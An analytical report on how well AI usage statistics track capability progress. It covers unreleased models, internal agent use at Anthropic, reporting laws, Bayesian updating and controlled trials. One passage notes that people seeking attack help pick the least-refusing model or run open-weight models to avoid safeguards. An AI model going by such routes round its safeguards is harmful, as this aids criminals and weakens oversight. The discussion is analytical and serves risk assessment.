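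Anthropic compares these longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can succeed half the time on tasks that take humans nearly five hours. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

The two numbers measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take human experts, whereas Anthropic timed Claude itself. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of its work equals almost five hours of human work, and the apparent gap disappears for the longest turns. METR's tasks also have no real-world consequences, and no users interrupt them.

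Anthropic's second argument is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. If ability had driven the growth, each release should have produced a jump. This is suggestive, but people don't all switch to a new model or think of harder tasks on the same day, so a jump in ability could also produce a smooth curve.

Changes in behavior as users gain experience are more convincing evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. A model that can safely work unattended for an experienced user could probably do so for many beginners. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to supervise the model instead of approving each step, which takes skill. Some of the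 autonomy that beginners don't use may therefore be available only to people who know when to step in.

METR's estimates have risen since Anthropic's study. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate is rough because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. But even the low end of the interval is well above five hours, and users would have had to give models much more autonomy for usage to keep pace with these estimates.

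### Where usage is most likely to stay flat

Usage can stay flat while models improve if their mistakes are hard to find and take a long time to fix. Suppose a lawyer can draft a clause in an hour or get one from a model in five minutes, but a missed mistake causes 100 hours of work later. If the model's draft is right with probability *p*, using it unchecked takes 5 + 6,000(1 − *p*) minutes on average, including any later work, which is less than an hour only when *p* exceeds 99.1%. If the lawyer instead spends 50 minutes checking each draft and rewrites the bad ones, *p* must still exceed 91.7% to save time. A model could therefore go from 20% to 90% correct without giving the lawyer a reason to use it.

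Professional legal work is therefore the domain most likely to look stagnant in usage data. Checking a model's work takes expertise, many documents are confidential, and lawyers outside OpenAI have barely started using Codex. Professional use in clinical medicine faces similar obstacles. But people already ask chatbots many questions about their own health, so usage in a broad "health" category could rise while doctors' use stayed flat.

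Clerical work scores high on theoretical exposure to AI, but Bick and colleagues found that people use AI for it less than that exposure predicts. Much of this work should be easier to check than legal advice, so new software or permission to share records could increase use a lot even if the models stay the same. In science, the use of models to propose hypotheses may look flat for a different reason, because laboratories already have more ideas than they can test.

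Finance is less clear. Anthropic groups it with law and medicine as a field where the effort of checking agents' work could slow trust in them. But financial analysts are already among the occupations with the highest observed exposure, and Bick and colleagues found that business and finance occupations are among the heaviest users of AI. Usage data will probably capture routine financial analysis but may not capture decisions that move money.

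Usage data is least likely to miss what models can do in software, since programmers can run tests and undo changes. Software made up nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

When a barrier does fall in one of the quieter domains, use may rise abruptly, as it did among OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams.

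## What does usage miss when models are unreleased, restricted or out of view?

Nobody outside OpenAI had access to the model that disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May 2026, so its ability could not have appeared in public usage data. This differs from low use by people who do have access, such as the lawyers outside OpenAI who barely used Codex that year. Public usage data also misses most of what AI companies' own staff do with models, many dangerous uses, and products whose usage records are unpublished.

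### Results from unreleased models

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. The best known arrangement, a rescaled grid, gives

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

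pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, the exponent shrinks towards 1, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. That is small, but an exponent fixed at 1.014 eventually beats one that keeps shrinking towards 1.

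OpenAI's researchers got the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and outside mathematicians checked it. The model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was "exciting in itself". ChatGPT's usage figures could not have given any sign of this result, because ChatGPT's users did not have the model.

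In the second case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

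The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how large the advance was. But both companies had planned to move to the newer standards several years from now, and they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Hurrying this move is expensive, which suggests that they take the findings seriously.

People who followed published research had some warning, but no usage series gave a comparable one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, but 130 days before the joint statement, they showed that models could help find new attacks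 on cryptography.

### How long is the gap?

Neither announcement gives enough dates to calculate how long the model was used before its release. OpenAI did not name the model behind the geometry proof or say when researchers first used it. Both companies are withholding the exact timeline for the cryptographic findings, and the models were still unreleased as of 5 December.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 50 days after announcing the proof. If the internal model that produced the proof was a version of GPT-5.6, the public waited at least 50 days for it, plus the time outside mathematicians spent checking the proof before the announcement. The wait was longer if it was a later model.

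The delay in publishing usage figures adds to this. Suppose a company's staff start using a model on 3 July, the public gets it on 1 September, and September's usage figures come out on 26 October. Those figures appear 115 days after the first internal use, and customers had no access to the model for the first 60 of those days.

A release can also be partial. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model broadly, but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Data from ordinary accounts after such a release would reflect use of a weaker product than the one OpenAI tested. The testers' use would be hard to interpret too, since it could double just because OpenAI had admitted twice as many testers.

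### Agents at work inside Anthropic

AI companies' employees can use models before customers do, and Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its own staff. Wilmers and colleagues reported a six-to-one ratio of agents' hours to employees' hours for August 2026. Agents' hours had first passed employees' hours in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so the ratio doubled about every two months.

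Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains how Anthropic calculated the six-to-one ratio. Anthropic added up the running time of sessions that employees directed, excluding any wait longer than 30 minutes, and compared the total with headcount at an assumed 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore represents 240 agent hours per employee per week, or an average of about 1.4 agents running around the clock for each employee.

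This is a poor measure of ability, because a slow agent adds more hours than a fast one doing the same job. Some of the six hours may not be work. Agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The calculation appears to remove only the longer waits. Agents' hours also don't always replace people's. In an earlier survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

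The study's output figures are closer to capability. As agents spread, Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the rise can't be explained by adopters having always been more productive. But people may have adopted the tools just as they took on more work, and the researchers caution that "tool adoption is not random". A contract is a better unit than a line of code for tracking legal ability, although a fast-growing company may sign more routine contracts that are quick to process.

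Figures for individual departments would be the most useful for following domains. Hochstein describes a chart of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token. Reversing the calculation gives the approximate number of tokens:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Implied tokens per week |
|---|---|---|
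| Marketing and communications | 12 | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 8.5 million |

Engineers' agents wrote about 16 times as much as the agents of legal and policy staff. A single measurement can't show a change over time, but if Anthropic repeated the measurement every month, a sudden rise in legal output could be an early sign that a new model had become useful for legal work.

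### Could internal use give an earlier warning?

A company's internal usage data could, in principle, show advances before outside usage does. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as they get a new model, whereas the public may take weeks to discover what has changed. Internal use can also grow quickly while outside use stays low, as it did when OpenAI's legal teams adopted Codex. And a company knows which model handled each session, so it could separate the effects of a new model from those of a new product.

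Anthropic has so far published its figures too late for them to serve as a warning. It reported on 16 October that agents had overtaken employees in March, at least 199 days earlier. Even the August figure came out 46 days after the month ended, compared with 26 days for OpenAI's latest Signals release.

Employees' use may also reflect what their employer expects. One employee described a pressure to "use Claude for everything". If staff use Claude partly because colleagues expect it, their use can rise even in a domain where it helps very little.

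Surveys of employees about what the models can do also have problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of giving well-calibrated answers. Session logs would avoid some of these faults, but they would still reflect the pressure on employees to use Claude.

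Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

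The evaluators could examine internal usage records, but they used benchmark scores to measure the rate of progress behind that estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4.

It is unclear how much the usage records influenced METR's judgment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real drawback of openness, particularly for a company worried about the pace of AI development. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,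 so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

Summaries can leave out important uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

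Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have reached a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered.

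A monthly index of internal use could be faster and reveal less. For each domain, a company could publish the share of staff sessions that ended in verified success on tasks of a fixed difficulty. It could combine results from all its models, released and unreleased, so that competitors would learn little about any one of them. If the share for legal work jumped before a release, that would be an early sign of improving capability, provided the company had not changed which staff it sampled.

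### What the law requires companies to report

Neither California nor the European Union requires companies to publish statistics on what their staff use AI for. California comes closer to covering internal use. Its 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from using their own models internally. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

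The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That definition would not cover a model disproving a conjecture in geometry or becoming excellent at drafting leases. The cryptographic findings might have appeared in a summary, but the public would not have seen it, because the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

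Most of the duties that the EU's AI Act sets for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. Under the Act's preamble, a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside those duties if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Companies must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations. The Commission may therefore learn that a powerful model exists before its release, but the notification doesn't cover how staff use it.

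### Dangerous uses

Usage counts are least informative about abilities that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer systems. Few people want to use models this way, and those who do have reasons to hide it. Models refuse many of their requests, and companies ban users who persist, so the count stays low however capable the model is.

A low count is evidence of low ability only if high ability would probably have produced a higher count. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can help with some kind of attack. If the count would be low 99% of the time for a model that can't help and 95% of the time for one that can, a low count lowers that chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%.

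The categories can also hide dangerous uses. None of OpenAI's 24 topic labels is for attacks on computers, so a request for help with one would probably count as programming. Even if such requests had their own label, it would be suppressed unless they made up about 0.01% of a worldwide sample. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, that is roughly eight million messages a month, and a much rarer use could alarm a government.

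Recorded use of a dangerous ability might even fall as models improve, because companies add safeguards when they discover that a model has it. OpenAI and Anthropic are now strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the safeguards work, successful use of models for this purpose will fall after the companies have found that the models are good at it.

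The amount of abuse also depends on how readily a model complies with harmful requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated abuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on safety. If people seeking harmful help prefer whichever model refuses least, the model with the most recorded abuse may not be the most capable.

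Companies' threat reports cover some of what usage data misses. They describe misuse that a company's investigators have found and usually stopped, and Anthropic has used its findings to warn that AI is enabling cybercrime. A well-documented case can show that a model was useful to someone in real conditions, which usage shares and laboratory tests cannot show. But the attacker may have done the hardest parts without AI, so investigators need to work out what the model contributed.

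Threat reports can't show how common misuse is, because they cover only the cases that a company detected and chose to describe, and nobody knows how many it missed. If the number of reported cases doubled in a year, models might have become more useful to criminals, or the company might have hired more investigators. Testing models before release is a better way to track harmful capabilities, because testers can remove the safeguards and don't have to wait for somebody to cause harm.

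### Use that no series counts

Some of the missing use is ordinary office work. OpenAI leaves enterprise accounts out of its data on individuals and covers them in a separate series, Enterprise Signals, which tracks adoption by industry and business function. An analyst combining the two series would need to know how much of OpenAI's total use each represents, because a shift towards enterprise accounts can raise a domain's overall share even when its share in each series stays the same.

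Anthropic's index has a similar gap because its API data covers only traffic sent directly to Anthropic's service. It misses companies that use Claude through a cloud provider. Banks and hospitals that already keep their data with a cloud provider may well prefer to use Claude that way. If so, the index under-represents finance and medicine in particular, and growth in either could be larger than it appears.

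Use of open-weight models leaves even fewer records. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. A law firm might do this to keep clients' documents in its building, and a criminal might do it to avoid safeguards and bans. The unrecorded use is therefore likely concentrated in confidential and dangerous work, where the other series are already weak.

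Download counts don't show how much an open-weight model is used, because one download can serve a whole hospital for a year while another may sit unused on a student's laptop. Benchmarks work much better for these models, since outside researchers can test them without permission and as often as they like.

The main usage series, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, also do not cover xAI's Grok or the assistant from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If one of these became the best model for chemistry and chemists switched to it, chemistry use could fall in all of these series even as AI got better at chemistry.

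Surveys of workers can catch some of the use that a company's logs miss, because they can cover AI in general instead of one company's product. Bick and colleagues' survey of US workers, for example, would count a chemist who used Grok or a model run on the laboratory's own computers. But surveys are slower than logs, and few respondents could reliably report which version of a model they used or how often it succeeded.

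## How much should a shift in usage change an estimate of progress?

A rise in usage in a domain should usually make an analyst slightly more confident that models have improved there. The increase in confidence should be larger if the analyst can rule out other causes of the rise, and larger still if independent evidence shows that the models did the tasks successfully.

### Six checks on a new figure

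Suppose an AI company reports that accounting rose from 1.0% to 1.5% of its chatbot's conversations between one quarter and the next. The analyst should start with the easiest checks, because they may show that there was no real rise to explain.

The value of comparing usage between two quarters depends first on whether the company produced both figures with the same classifier, categories, sampling and products. If a company changes any of these, as Anthropic did in June 2026, without recalculating the earlier quarter, the comparison is worth very little.

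If the series is unbroken, the analyst should check that the number of accounting conversations rose as well as their share. Suppose students were away for the summer and total conversations fell from 100 million to 60 million. If accounting conversations fell from 1 million to 900,000, their share would still rise by half, from 1% to 1.5%. In version 1.0 of Signals, OpenAI published only shares and ranks, so an analyst would have to find the totals elsewhere.

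The rise should also appear among people who already used the chatbot, since an influx of bookkeepers would by itself raise accounting's share of usage. But OpenAI found that existing users also try new kinds of task over time, so it is fairer to compare people at the same stage, such as those in their sixth month of use in June with those in their sixth month in September.

The next step is to check other products and other companies. If accounting use rose in a company's chatbot and fell by a similar amount in its agent, accountants probably just switched products. If accounting use rises at every company in the same week, a tax deadline is a likelier cause than better models. But if it rises at one company after a July release and at another after a September release, the time of year is unlikely to explain both rises.

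The analyst also needs to know whether the work got done. If capabilities are advancing, success rates should rise on tasks of similar difficulty, or people should hand over longer jobs without the failure rate rising. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. More human help therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement, although the staff may have become better at instructing Claude.

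The analyst should also look at benchmarks for the same domain. If scores rose before the usage figure came out, the estimate should already have risen. Some of the extra use may even come from people who tried the model after reading that it scored well.

### When use and benchmarks agree or disagree

| Use | Benchmark scores | Likeliest explanation | What to investigate next |
|---|---|---|---|
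| Rising | Rising | Models improved, and people find the improvement useful | Whether success rose on tasks of fixed difficulty |
| Rising | Flat | A new product, a lower price or different users; less often, progress that the tests miss | Whether scores are near their maximum, and whether use of older models also rose |
| Flat | Rising | Models improved, but people haven't adopted the ability or use it in another product | Use in other products, and hand-graded tests on real work |
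| Flat | Flat | Little progress in public models | Whether the tests cover the domain, and what unreleased models can do |

Rising use with flat scores is the hardest combination to interpret. A company could narrow the possible explanations by comparing people who got a new model with people who stayed on the old one. If use for accounting rose by half in both groups, the new model probably wasn't the cause. This comparison works best when the company assigns the new model at random, since people who choose it may have more demanding work.

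When benchmark scores rise and usage stays flat, the scores are usually the better guide to progress. This was true of programming, where ChatGPT's usage shares did not reflect the improvement. Hand-graded tests can show whether the gain extends beyond the benchmark.

If both are flat, the tests may be failing to detect progress. Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve rapidly.

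### Turning the evidence into a number

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate.

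Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that models advanced at accounting this quarter. The analyst needs to define "advanced" before seeing the usage figures, for example as the best public model completing at least 10 percentage points more of a fixed set of accounting jobs. The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

Suppose accounting use rises noticeably in 20% of quarters with an advance and 10% of quarters without one. Because a rise is twice as likely if models advanced, seeing one doubles the odds of an advance to 0.86, a probability of 46%.

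A second company, with its own logs and classifier, then reports that verified success rose on accounting jobs of fixed difficulty. If such a report appears in 30% of quarters with an advance and 10% of quarters without one, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds of an advance rise to 2.57, a probability of 72%.

The earlier checks matter because they change these ratios. If the first company had also cut its prices, a rise in use would be nearly as likely without an advance (perhaps 30%) as with one (perhaps 36%). The ratio would then be only 1.2, and the rise would move the estimated probability of an advance from 30% to 34% instead of to 46%.

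The ratios in this example are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. Ratios of 1.5 and 2 would give a final probability of 56%, while 3 and 5 would give 87%. An analyst could try to estimate the ratios from past quarters in a domain with good benchmarks, but Signals covers only nine quarters so far. A more practical safeguard is to record each estimate and check it later. For example, about seven in ten of the domains given a 70% probability should have advanced.

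### Why two figures from the same logs count for less

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the errors in the figures are independent. Errors in figures from one company are often related. In version 1.0 of Signals, for example, every series came from the same 100,000 messages a month. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic measured success, complexity and autonomy by asking Claude questions about one set of transcripts.

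Suppose a new classifier starts counting simple expense claims as accounting. Accounting's share rises, and because expense claims are easy, its success rate rises too. Let a fault like this raise both figures in one quarter out of 50, while each figure taken alone stays as reliable as before:

| | Both rise if models advanced | Both rise if they did not | Likelihood ratio | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
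| Independent errors | 6.0% | 1.0% | 6.0 | 72% |
| Shared fault in one quarter out of 50 | 7.1% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 54% |

When a single fault can raise both figures, the second figure increases the estimated probability of an advance by only eight points, from 46% based on usage alone to 54%. Without a shared fault, both figures would rise by coincidence in just 1% of quarters with no advance, so even a rare fault causes most of the false alarms.

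Other domains can help expose such a fault. If the success rates for recipes and travel plans also jumped in the same month, the company may have changed how it judges success.

### When nothing changes

A quarter with no rise in accounting use is weak evidence against progress. In the example, use fails to rise in 80% of quarters with an advance and 90% of quarters without one. The ratio of these rates is 0.89, which lowers the estimated probability of an advance only from 30% to 28%.

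Flat usage should count as stronger evidence against an advance in fields where people respond quickly to better models. If usage rose in 60% of quarters with an advance and 30% of quarters without one, a rise would be twice as likely with an advance, and no rise would lower a 30% estimate that an advance had occurred to about 20%. Software might be one such field if the analyst had figures for coding agents as well as chat. Legal work is closer to a field where people respond slowly.

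### Should analysts watch productivity and delegation instead?

In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra says benchmarks are the easiest evidence to collect but the least informative. Cotra doubts that even perfect scores on the benchmarks of the time would show that a model was dangerous, and wants real-world measures alongside them.

Cotra proposes measuring how many decisions AI companies leave to AI by tracking the fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Companies often announce how much of their code AI writes, but people may still check all of it. If AI also reviews the code, this suggests both that it is more capable and that the company defers to it more.

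However, the fraction is easy to distort. Suppose AI writes and reviews 20 of a company's 100 pull requests. If agents start splitting each of their changes into three, they account for 60 of 140, and the fraction rises from 20% to 43% with no extra work done. A company in a hurry might also raise the fraction by relaxing its review rules, without having a better model.

Cotra's ultimate measure is observed productivity, such as whether a company's researchers are making discoveries faster. Cotra calls this "a very late but also very clear signal". It measures what people achieve with AI, which a usage share does not.

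Productivity can also understate what a model can do, because other work limits output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The revisions suggest that agents were better at producing code than at producing code that reviewers would accept.

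A similar limit came up in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, which tried to infer researchers' productivity from Anthropic's code output. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't go any faster, making coding *k* times as fast multiplies total output by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/*k*).

Coding ten times as fast gives 1.82 times the output, and coding a hundred times as fast gives 1.98. The second tenfold speedup increases output by only 9%, so productivity can level off while ability keeps rising, much as benchmark scores do near their maximum. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis and its conclusion.

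This limit is less of a flaw for Cotra, who mainly wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI development. Slow reviews affect that speed, so the measure should reflect them. Someone asking whether models have improved at coding needs a measure that excludes the effect of slow reviews.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to measure the speed-up even with inside access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

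*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) looks at revenue, which at least shows that customers value the product enough to pay for it. Revenue at frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when Todd wrote in 2026.

As Todd points out, part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger share of total revenue. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Total revenue also doesn't show which domain improved.

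### The case for controlled tests

Controlled tests can separate the effect of a model from the effects of its users and their tasks. METR (2026) describes two trials in which experienced programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

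The second trial began in August 2025. Ten programmers who had also taken part in the first took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new participants, the estimate was 4% less.

METR considers these later results unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on five tasks and 80% on another five of equal length. The average saving is 45%, but if the programmer withholds three of the 80% tasks, the measured saving falls to 30%.

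These refusals to work without AI are a sign that programmers had come to value it more, but they don't show how much of the change came from better models. A trial that compares two models can avoid such refusals, because every participant can use AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. The pilot randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

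This comes close to measuring what a new model adds when people work with it, but the pilot covered only one task, and its result is one that a computer can time. An equivalent trial in accounting would need a varied set of jobs, as well as accountants to grade the work. Usage data could help researchers choose jobs that people bring to AI.

Controlled tests can also be combined with Cotra's preferred measures. Cotra would like AI companies to run randomised trials when they introduce products internally, to see whether teams that get them earlier become more productive. A company could give a new model to a random half of its finance teams first, then compare how many accounts each half reconciled and how many errors auditors found.

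Companies may be reluctant to publish such results. Cotra notes that unusually fast progress could encourage competitors to copy a company, while slow progress would embarrass it in front of investors.
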